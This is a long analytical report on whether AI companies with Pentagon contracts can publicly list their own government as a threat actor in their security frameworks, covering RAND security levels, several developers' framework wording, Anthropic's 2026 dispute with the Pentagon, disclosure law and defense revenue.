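# Whether an AI company that supplies its country's military can publicly name its own government as a security threat

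## The argument, its premises and the reply

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, publish documents describing the dangers they guard against, including theft of their models. Several of these companies also sell to the US military. One argument holds that a company with Pentagon contracts could not publish a security document that lists the US government as a possible attacker, next to the intelligence services of China or Russia, because the government would take offense and could do the company more harm than the statement was worth. The reply is that companies with secret government work already isolate parts of their business, and that telephone and cloud companies have kept selling to the government after resisting its demands.

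### Weights, frameworks and clearances

An attacker would most want an AI company's model weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how a model responds. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, described a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". Whoever copies the file gets a finished model without spending years on research or paying for the computing. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, warned that an attacker with the weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A state might want them for cyberattacks or weapons work, or to save its own companies the cost of catching up. Stolen weights may also come without any of the developer's safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a thief faces none of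 the legal and commercial pressures that push developers toward caution.

A company's home state is the government of the country where it has its headquarters and whose law it must obey. A home state has less need than a foreign one to steal the company's models, because it can buy access to them. When the Pentagon ran Anthropic's model Claude on its own systems, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But a government can buy only what the company agrees to sell, and it might also want an unreleased model or a version that never refuses a request.

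A security framework is a published document in which an AI developer states what risks it guards against and how. A threat actor is a person, group or state that a security plan treats as a possible attacker. The choice of threat actors largely determines how much a developer spends, because defenses that stop a criminal gang will not stop a foreign intelligence service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some developers that promise to secure their model weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, and others that have made no public security commitment.

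A facility clearance is official approval for a company to handle classified work. Employees who see secrets also need personal clearances. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which allowed the company to support classified projects. The government can also withdraw a facility clearance.

### How AI developers became defense suppliers

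A defense supplier sells to its country's military or intelligence agencies, directly or through another contractor. In 2024 OpenAI dropped the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. That November Anthropic teamed up with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defense contracts, to bring its models to US intelligence agencies. Maginative's *OpenAI Awarded $200M US Defense Contract, Announces OpenAI for Government* mentions this alongside Meta's decision to open its Llama models to defense contractors. In June 2025 OpenAI won a direct Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*. By mid-July Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI had two-year contracts with the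 same limit, as Bowden (2025) reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. The figure is a ceiling, as Kelly (2025) called it in Google's announcement, so the Pentagon may spend less. xAI and then OpenAI reached agreements for classified work in February 2026, and on May 1 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Anthropic was not included because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in March, in a dispute over limits on military use. This designation is a formal finding that excludes a supplier's products from certain government systems on security grounds. At the end of August, xAI's and OpenAI's chatbots joined Google's on the Pentagon's general AI portal, as Vincent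 (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

The contracts cover more than software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents, many of them heavily redacted, that journalists obtained by suing. Under all four 2025 agreements, the companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, and the Pentagon may brief the companies on its missions and on threats. A February 2026 amendment has OpenAI place its own engineers inside the military, potentially in combatant commands.

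That exchange is valuable to AI developers apart from the money, because they lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. A company that wants early warning of a foreign break-in has reason to stay on good terms with the one government that might provide it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the later agreements also restrict what a supplier may publish about its customer. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the defense secretary in July that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the May contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use".

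### The four premises, and a separate claim

Naming means stating in a public document that a particular government is a threat actor. The argument that a defense supplier cannot name its home state rests on four premises:

1. The company depends on defense revenue and on its clearances.
2. The government, as a customer, would read the naming as hostility.
3. The government could impose a loss larger than the naming is worth, and it would.
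4. Neither the courts nor other customers would make good that loss in time.

The 2025 contracts alone cannot support Premise 1. OpenAI had sales of about $10 billion a year when it won its contract, so even the full $200 million was 2 percent of that, and TechSpot expected the contract to add very little to revenue. Any real dependence must come from elsewhere, such as agencies that keep renewing a product once they have accredited it, or defense contractors that build the model into what they sell.

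Premise 2 is a guess about how officials would read such a statement. They might see a line in a technical document as routine thoroughness, much as a bank plans for theft by its own staff without accusing anyone. But one piece of evidence suggests otherwise. In the memo that justified Anthropic's designation, a Pentagon official cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it. Anthropic had been arguing publicly about terms of use, which is milder than calling the government a possible attacker.

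Premise 3 involves both the government's power to retaliate and its will to do so. Washington can certainly cancel contracts and withdraw clearances, but a military that has built its work around a product harms itself by cutting off the supplier. The difficulty with premise 4 is time, because a company that wins its lawsuit may still have lost customers while it waited for judgment.

In rough form, naming does not pay when

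p × L × (1 − r) > B

where p is the chance that the government retaliates, L is the loss it would then impose, r is the share of that loss that courts and other customers restore in time, and B is what the company gains by naming. Nobody has good numbers for any of these. The formula is still useful because it makes plain that the premises trade off against each other. If the loss would be very large, a small chance of retaliation is enough, and a company with hardly any defense revenue could still be vulnerable if the government can frighten away its other customers.

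A separate claim is that existing frameworks leave out the home state *because* the companies are defense suppliers. This explanation could be false even if all four premises are true. The people who wrote a framework may never have considered their own government, or may have thought it pointless to promise protection against a state that can send a court order. If a framework mentions no country at all, its omission of the United States needs no special explanation. If a company's framework left out the home state before its first defense deal, or if developers with no defense business also leave it out, supplier status is probably not the main cause.

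The commercial explanation has some support. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, raised the possibility that good security might make a company the US government's favored partner. A company that wrote its security plan with the government in mind would be unlikely to list it among the attackers.

### The reply

One half of the reply is that cleared firms compartmentalize, dividing staff, systems and information so that each person can reach only what the job needs. An AI company could keep the security staff who guard its weights apart from the people who serve the Pentagon, and the security staff could then prepare for any attacker they thought likely, including their own government.

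Companies with security clearances also resist the government. Telephone and cloud companies have refused surveillance demands or fought them in court. Microsoft, a longtime Pentagon supplier, wrote in December 2013 that government snooping potentially constituted an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker.

Compartmentalization proves less than it seems to. Restricting information inside a company does nothing to soften the government's reaction to being publicly named as a threat. At best, compartmentalization shows that a company can prepare quietly. The record of resistance bears more directly on premises 2 and 3 because it shows how the government has treated suppliers who opposed it. But most of those suppliers were contesting a specific order, which a company can do without describing the government as an attacker.

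### Naming, and three acts that resemble it

Publicly naming the government as a threat is easy to confuse with planning for that threat privately. A company that plans privately puts its home state on an internal list of threat actors and tells nobody. This poses little risk to its relationship with the military unless the list leaks, but outsiders cannot hold the company to a plan they have not seen.

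A company can also defend against its own government without naming it, by publishing defenses against a capability tier. A tier is a class of attackers defined by skill, budget and access, whatever their nationality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the published documents, quotes one developer's promise to make theft of its weights "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". Read literally, the promise covers the US National Security Agency as well as its Chinese and Russian counterparts, but officials in Washington have nothing to object to because it doesn't name any government.

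Refusing a particular demand is also different from naming the government as a threat. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but went on offering the military most other uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, came somewhat nearer to naming his own government in January 2026, when he called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies in *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. But the essay is about democracies in general, and that is still some distance from naming one government as a threat in a security plan.

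These differences bear on B. A company that defends against every state-level attacker already gets most of the protection without naming its own government. Naming it mainly lets employees, foreign customers and legislators know that the company has its own government in mind, so they can ask what it is doing about the threat.

### What a home state might do

The worry about home states does not depend on any particular administration being wicked. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that heads of state and military officials are among the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize power, and that this could happen even in established democracies. But a government can threaten an AI company, or misuse its work, in quite different ways.

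Covert access means getting in without legal process, by hacking, interception or a planted insider. In October 2013 the Washington Post, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the National Security Agency had tapped the private links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centers.

Legal compulsion means obtaining data, models or services through a court order, statute or directive. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. The Act is a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production.

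Customer misuse means using a purchased product in ways the supplier objects to. An agency would be misusing Claude, for example, if it ran Americans' records through it for mass surveillance, against the usage policy in its contract. Anthropic might never find out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it. AI companies in general face this problem. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that their contracts often require them to retain no data at all, which leaves them poorly placed to police misuse.

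A framework for protecting model weights deals best with covert access. Encryption and access controls work against a hacker regardless of who employs him, but they do little against a lawful order to grant access and nothing against a customer who already has the model. How much a company offends its government probably also depends on which kind of access it names. Listing the government as a source of covert access suggests that it might break in, while writing that it can compel disclosure describes the law. Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for some sentences a company might publish than for others.

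### What "commercially untenable" means

The argument's conclusion is that naming the government as a threat would be commercially untenable, which could mean that the company would fail or only that it would lose its defense business. Failure is hard to believe of a firm whose Pentagon contract is worth 2 percent of its annual revenue, unless the government can also drive off its other customers. Losing the defense business is far easier to believe, but a company might accept that loss and prosper.

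Or it could mean that naming the government does the company more harm than good. This is the reading tested here, because it is the one a board would have to decide on. The argument also succeeds fairly easily on this reading. If a company can protect its weights just as well without naming anyone, B is small, and even a modest chance of a modest loss outweighs it.

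## Whom AI companies' published security frameworks say they defend against

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI do not name any government, including those of China, Russia and the United States, as a threat actor in their main safety frameworks. Some describe possible thieves by type, such as criminals, insiders or states, and others don't describe them at all. A company's description of how strong an attacker it is prepared for is the only guide to whether it promises to keep out the National Security Agency.

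### RAND's levels

Several companies describe the attackers they defend against in terms borrowed from RAND. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) divides attacks into five operational capacity levels, according to the people, time and money behind them.

| Level | Typical attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
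| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the world's best agencies on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND paired these with five security levels. A company at security level 3 can probably stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee, but not an intelligence service that targets it. At security level 5, it could plausibly stop even most top-priority operations. RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach that level.

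The NSA belongs at levels 4 and 5 of RAND's scale, but the scale probably underrates the threat from a developer's own government. RAND assumes that attackers at the top two levels have legal cover and can intercept communications. For a foreign service, legal cover means that its hackers are safe from arrest while they stay in their own country. A domestic agency may have an authorization that is valid where the servers are, and may be able to require a phone or cloud company to help. A developer that could stop a $10 million foreign operation might well fail to stop a domestic one with the same budget.

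Legal compulsion doesn't fit on the scale at all. RAND was measuring break-ins, and a court order needs neither hackers nor a budget.

### How the companies describe attackers

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Those versions date mostly from 2025, and companies revise their policies often. Anthropic has published five new versions since.

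xAI's wording, from August 2025, is the narrowest. The company says its security is good enough to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor", which leaves out every government. Microsoft, in February 2025, promised that models it rates as high-risk would have protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". For models with critical risk it promised its strongest safeguards, and conceded that the industry's practices needed more work before they could stop highly advanced attackers.

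Also in February 2025, Meta and Amazon described what they aimed to prevent without identifying the attacker. Meta wrote of preventing "hacking or exfiltration" (copying data out of a system), and said that for its most dangerous models it would do so as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Amazon wrote of preventing unauthorized access to model weights, because a malicious actor who obtained them could remove the safeguards.

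Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, recommends security level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Of the recommended levels, only level 4 has a good chance against an intelligence service.

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework lists the kinds of security practice the company expects to need, but not the attackers it expects to stop. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called for OpenAI to discuss which threats and actors it did and did not plan to withstand, and cited Anthropic's policy as the example to follow. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classified a model that can find and exploit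 unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI is preparing a new version. OpenAI also published a separate document for regulators in May 2026.

### Anthropic's wording, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has been the most explicit of the seven and logs its changes, so its policy best shows how wording on states has developed. In the first version, in September 2023, Anthropic said that once its models became more dangerous, it would make them hard for non-state attackers to steal and expensive for states to steal, but it named no state. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on October 15, 2024 and set out which attackers were in and out of scope.

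Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) drew finer distinctions among attackers. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, designed for models that could help a person with basic technical training build a biological or chemical weapon, were meant to defend against hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. They were also meant to defend against state-sponsored programs that used broad techniques not aimed at Anthropic in particular. The policy put two groups out of scope: state programs that specifically targeted the company, for instance with new attack methods or by compromising an insider, and roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

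Version 2.2 also excluded every insider working for a state, and every employee who had standing access to the systems that handle the weights or could request it. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic (2026), its running history of the policy. The change took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic said that the danger at this stage came from large numbers of people tricking the model into helping them, and that the few employees able to steal it hardly changed the risk.

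It left out states for a similar reason. A state able to carry out a targeted theft would gain little extra ability to do harm from a model of this kind. This applies at least as well to the United States, which has its own weapons laboratories, as to any foreign power, so Anthropic did not need to treat its home country as a special case.

Anthropic had first judged protection against states unnecessary, but by February 2026 it was giving another reason for leaving them out of scope. Its *Risk Report* (2026) says that defending against nation-state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". States were still out of scope in the August report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, Anthropic says that no developer of the most advanced models meets that standard.

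Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models still cited it at the start of September. The policy describes what a developer should be able to show once AI can replace a company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, including that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks this probably means security close to RAND's level 4. The defenses should be strong enough for the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". The changes logged since February don't mention this passage, so it most likely dates from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite released on February 24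 during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

The new wording is broader than the old, but Anthropic commits to less. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to protect any model that could dramatically accelerate AI research against theft by state-level adversaries. Version 3.4 recommends the equivalent standard to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone, because the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. Anthropic plans ambitious research into security against "the world's best-resourced attackers", but it promises to meet the full standard only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

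The phrase "top-tier states" does not exempt the United States, the most obvious member of the group, but two other terms could be read as exempting it. One is "plausible", since a company may judge that its own government would not steal from it. The other is the safety regime, because Anthropic writes that actors subject to such a regime need not be treated as threats to each other's weights. That sentence seems meant for rival developers, and no such regime exists yet. If Washington set one up, though, an agency could argue that it was also subject to the regime, and the exemption would then cover the government when it had the most power over the industry.

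The same passage of version 3.4 calls for controls on Anthropic's employees "up to and including the company's CEO", so that nobody inside can get around the rules on using the model. Nobody has read this as an accusation against Dario Amodei. The February report also comes close to discussing home governments. It warns that automated research under human control could upset the balance of power "both within and between nations", so Anthropic has presumably thought about the governments of those nations.

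### Three ways to lose the weights

A foreign intelligence service could break into an AI company and copy its best model. An agency of the company's own government could do the same in secret, perhaps through an employee it has recruited. The government could also serve the company with an order to hand over the weights.

| Wording | Foreign service steals the weights | Home-state agency steals them covertly | Home state orders the company to hand them over |
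|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 protections now in force | Excluded if it targets the company | Excluded if it targets the company | Excluded |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 recommendation | Covered | Covered on its face, unless judged implausible | Excluded |
| Google DeepMind, security level 4 | Covered, short of a top-priority operation | Covered in principle, with less margin | Excluded |
| Microsoft, high-risk models | Excluded, except perhaps through an insider | Excluded, except perhaps through an insider | Excluded |
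| xAI | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Meta | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Amazon | Covered | Covered | Excluded if lawful |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

No company distinguishes between foreign and domestic thieves in its framework. Those that leave out their own government's spies also leave out every other government's. "Covered" describes a framework's wording, not the company's defenses. Meta's phrase includes any hacker, but a company can write such a phrase without being able to stop the NSA or a similarly capable attacker.

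The last column is nearly uniform for a different reason. Security frameworks cover theft and unauthorized access, and a valid order makes the access authorized. Anthropic, for example, defined its security standards in 2025 as protection against "unauthorized access, theft, or compromise by malicious actors". Officials acting under a statute are not thieves or, in the usual sense, malicious actors. The case is harder when the company believes an order is unlawful, as Anthropic might have if the defense secretary had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The company would go to court, but its framework wouldn't specify what staff should do with the weights in the meantime.

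A company's own government may not need any of these methods if it already runs the model. In February Anthropic listed a version called Claude Gov on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. It is trained to refuse fewer national security requests, and Anthropic wrote that it did "not currently monitor usage" on those clouds.

### Before and after the first defense contract

A company's wording before and after its first defense contract can be compared only if it published a framework before signing that contract. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were supplying the military or the intelligence agencies long before they wrote their frameworks. Meta published its framework three months after it opened its models to defense contractors.

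Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each published a security framework or a draft of one before their military deals. Anthropic's 2023 policy, published more than a year before its arrangement with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, referred to states only in general. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, weeks before it dropped its ban on military uses. It published the second version two months before it won its Pentagon contract. Neither version lists the US government as an attacker. xAI used the phrase about a motivated non-state actor in a February 2025 draft and kept it in August, a month after its contract.

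These companies' frameworks never listed their home state as a threat, so contracts did not cause them to remove it. The companies may still have left it out in anticipation of contracts. A company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon next year has the same reason for tact as one that sells to it now, and Anthropic was already writing exceptions for selected government agencies into its usage policy in June 2024.

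Developers with no American defense business are a second check. METR's collection has four candidates, and none lists its own government as a threat. Magic, a small American start-up that builds coding models, promised to harden its security against attempts to extract its weights but didn't describe who might make them. Cohere, in Canada, writes mostly about risks to the businesses that buy its models, and Naver, in South Korea, writes mostly about misuse and loss of control. G42, in the United Arab Emirates, goes further than most American companies by aiming, at its higher security levels, to resist thieves supported by state programs.

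These companies are imperfect comparisons. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so G42 may have stronger reasons not to name its own government than any American supplier has. Cohere also wants government customers. Magic is the best comparison, but one start-up with a short policy is weak evidence. Still, companies with and without Pentagon money follow the same pattern, which is evidence against the claim that supplier status is the main cause.

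### Other explanations

A company may think foreign theft is more likely because its home government can usually buy access. In its August report, as rud.is describes it, Anthropic similarly reasoned that stealing a model's weights becomes more attractive to attackers in general as the developer closes off legitimate or semi-legitimate access, for instance by checking customers more strictly. By that logic, a government with a contract has little reason to break in. But a government has more reason than before if a supplier has refused it or if it has cut the supplier off, so this explanation is weakest for a company in open conflict with the Pentagon.

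Anthropic names foreign countries when it catches misuse tied to them. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The commercial explanation predicts that Anthropic would name foreign countries but not the United States. The innocent explanation fits equally well, because a company can only report what it sees, and Anthropic wasn't watching what cleared officials did with Claude Gov. A documented case of Anthropic detecting an American operation and leaving it out would support the commercial explanation over the innocent one, but no such case is public.

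Another explanation is that no company can resist its own state's legal power, so a promise to do so would be empty. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's archive page, Anthropic suspended access to its two newest models on June 12, 2026, three days after launching them, because of a US export-control directive. The directive restricted a product rather than seizing one, but encryption would not have helped. The explanation accounts well for the missing orders in the last column of the table, but less well for covert access, because ordinary defenses do work against it and an agency without legal grounds would have the most reason to use it.

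Security teams also rely on their own governments, so they are unlikely to list agencies such as the NSA as threats. In 2025 Anthropic promised to align its protections, where appropriate, with guidance on deploying AI securely from the NSA, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Anthropic says in its September 2026 misuse report that it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate.

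Reliance of this kind would matter even to a developer with no defense revenue, so it is an alternative to the commercial explanation for leaving out the home state. But it also gives such a developer a reason not to offend the government. The alternative explanations therefore make it less clear why the home state is missing, but they do much less to show that a company could safely add it.

Some companies may also name their home state where outsiders cannot see it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may redact its risk reports for reasons that include complying with national security restrictions or contracts, though at least 200 employees get the full text. The August report lists ten security controls, and according to rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them. Nothing suggests that the missing passages concern the US government, but a published framework is poor evidence of what a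 security team privately plans for.

### What disclosure law requires

Until recently these documents were voluntary, and a company could describe attackers as vaguely as it liked. Two sets of rules now apply to most of the seven companies. The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has bound large developers since January 2026.

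The European code comes closer to requiring names. Signatories must set a "security goal" that specifies the threat actors their protections are meant to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The goal must take account of the current and expected near-term capabilities of the company's models. Meta's phrase "hacking or exfiltration" would hardly meet the requirement, because it specifies no actor. A capability tier, such as everyone up to RAND's level 3 plus insiders, could meet it, because the code requires signatories to specify kinds of attacker but not their nationalities.

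SB 53 requires less. A large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The framework need not identify those parties, so a developer can comply by describing attackers only by capability tier, or by listing controls without mentioning attackers at all. The word "unauthorized" again excludes anything done under a lawful order. The developer may also redact passages to protect its own cybersecurity or US national security, if it describes and justifies the redactions.

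California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and its definition expressly excludes the federal government's lawful activity. The law therefore does not require developers' frameworks to discuss lawful misuse by the federal government as a customer, or legal compulsion by it, however much damage either might do. Illegal covert access by a federal agency is still covered. The exclusion cannot explain the frameworks' wording in 2023 or 2025, but it now gives companies a respectable reason, unrelated to contracts, for not naming their own government.

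Companies are already writing frameworks to meet these rules. Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which covers its protection of model weights, and later applied it to the European code. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same two regimes on May 28. It builds on the company's existing Preparedness Framework and includes a section on security risk management. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), drawn mainly from the European code, is a template for developers that don't yet have a framework.

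The European code does create a new, private channel. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office its full framework and publishes, at most, a summary. An American company could therefore tell the office that it counts US agencies among its expected threat actors without saying so publicly. But a defense supplier might not want to confide that to a foreign regulator, since the US government might react worse to a leak from the AI Office than to a line in a public document.

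## How much AI companies depend on defense revenue and clearances

Premise 1, that the company depends on defense revenue and on its clearances, is false for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as far as direct revenue goes. Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement has a $200 million ceiling, so it could pay at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its run rate, meaning what it would earn in a year at its latest pace, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The agreement's yearly maximum is 0.12 percent of that. The run rate rose by $10 billion during October, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), which is about three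 times the agreement's yearly maximum each day.

OpenAI's contract was due to finish after about a year, so the company could receive the whole $200 million within twelve months. Its annualized revenue passed $20 billion around the end of 2025 and has grown since. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025.

| Company | Most the 2025 agreement could pay in a year | Annual revenue | Share |
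|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 million | $81 billion (run rate, October 2026) | 0.12% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | $20 billion (run rate, end of 2025) | 1% |
| Google | $100 million | $400 billion (Alphabet, 2025) | 0.025% |

Specialist suppliers depend more on government customers. Palantir earned about 55 percent of its $2.9 billion revenue in 2024 from governments, including $1.2 billion from US agencies. Lockheed Martin, which builds fighter jets and missiles, made 73 percent of its sales that year to the US government. Companies like these put much of their revenue at risk if they offend the US government.

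The ceilings are only a rough guide, because the Pentagon has since canceled its contracts with Anthropic and the figures leave out other defense business. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion through 2028, and the government has not published the value of the classified deals of May 2026. The missing sums would have to be very large to change the conclusion, though. Even if Google had won the whole cloud contract, it would make up only about 0.4 percent of Alphabet's revenue.

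In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply its government models to all three branches of the federal government and charged agencies a nominal $1. OpenAI made a similar offer. At these prices, the companies presumably expect to make money later, so they depend partly on revenue they do not have yet.

### Exposure through other customers

The government can also affect an AI company's sales to other customers. Many government contractors build Claude into their products or use it to write the code for them. Nearly all federal contracts contain a standard clause on supply-chain exclusions, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing by four technology trade associations. When the Pentagon excludes a supplier under the law that the clause enforces, contractors may not use that supplier's products in any part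 of the contract work.

The associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members that might have to re-engineer what they sell. They were writing in support of Anthropic, but their account is believable because a contractor may find it easier to switch models than to prove which of its projects used Claude. The damage also went beyond defense. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

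Hegseth's first announcement went further than the formal designation by forbidding any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defense. Amazon and Google are both military contractors, and Particle News lists both among the companies that supply Anthropic with computing capacity. Taken literally, the order would have cut Anthropic off from machines it needs to run Claude. The California court held that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a boycott, but a company could not have counted on that ruling in advance.

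More than a hundred businesses also contacted Anthropic, "expressing deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about the consequences of associating with it, and investors raised similar concerns. These worries matter more to Anthropic than they would to a company that sells mainly to consumers. Businesses accounted for about 80 percent of its revenue, and more than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026), a financial data company. A hundred customers would be a noticeable minority of a group that size. But the businesses that contacted Anthropic did not necessarily leave, and the judge cited no figure for how many customers did when describing the harm.

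Other agencies can do an AI company as much damage as the Pentagon can, or more. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export directive made Anthropic turn off two new models, though the department later lifted it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A developer with no defense business could receive the same order. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue the same way.

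### How large the loss could be

Anthropic told the California court that if it could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors, it expected its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients to fall by "50–100 percent" and its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut these figures, which imply a loss at least twenty times what the direct agreement could pay in a year. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would have been about a fifth of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate in February, which Particle News put at about $14 billion.

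Amodei sounded much calmer in public. He said the "vast majority" of customers would be "unaffected" because the designation applied only where customers used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, quoted him in an April order and described the financial risk to the company as "relatively contained" (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*).

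The two statements are compatible because they concern different punishments. Amodei meant the formal designation, which keeps Claude out of Pentagon work. The estimate of billions covered a ban on dealing with any agency or any defense contractor. The company also had reason to stress its losses when asking a judge for protection and to play them down when reassuring customers.

In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it first sells shares to the public. In it Anthropic warned that customers might put off purchases, drop them or demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies, especially government contractors, routinely print warnings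 about government policy. Leaving out a risk can bring a lawsuit. The warning therefore confirms that these losses are possible, but not that they are likely.

Government lawyers cited Anthropic's growth to argue that it had not really suffered. Its annualized revenue did rise from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion around the start of June. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, gave this little weight because she had blocked the government's measures on March 26, a month after they began. Sales made after that cannot show how the company would have done if the measures had stayed in force.

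Her point holds for the broad ban but less well for the narrow one. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which her injunction did not cover, and the D.C. Circuit left that designation in force. Pentagon contractors therefore could not use Claude on Pentagon work throughout Anthropic's growth that spring. The growth is good evidence that a company of this kind can survive exclusion from the Pentagon, but almost none that bears on whether it could survive a boycott by every firm that sells to the military.

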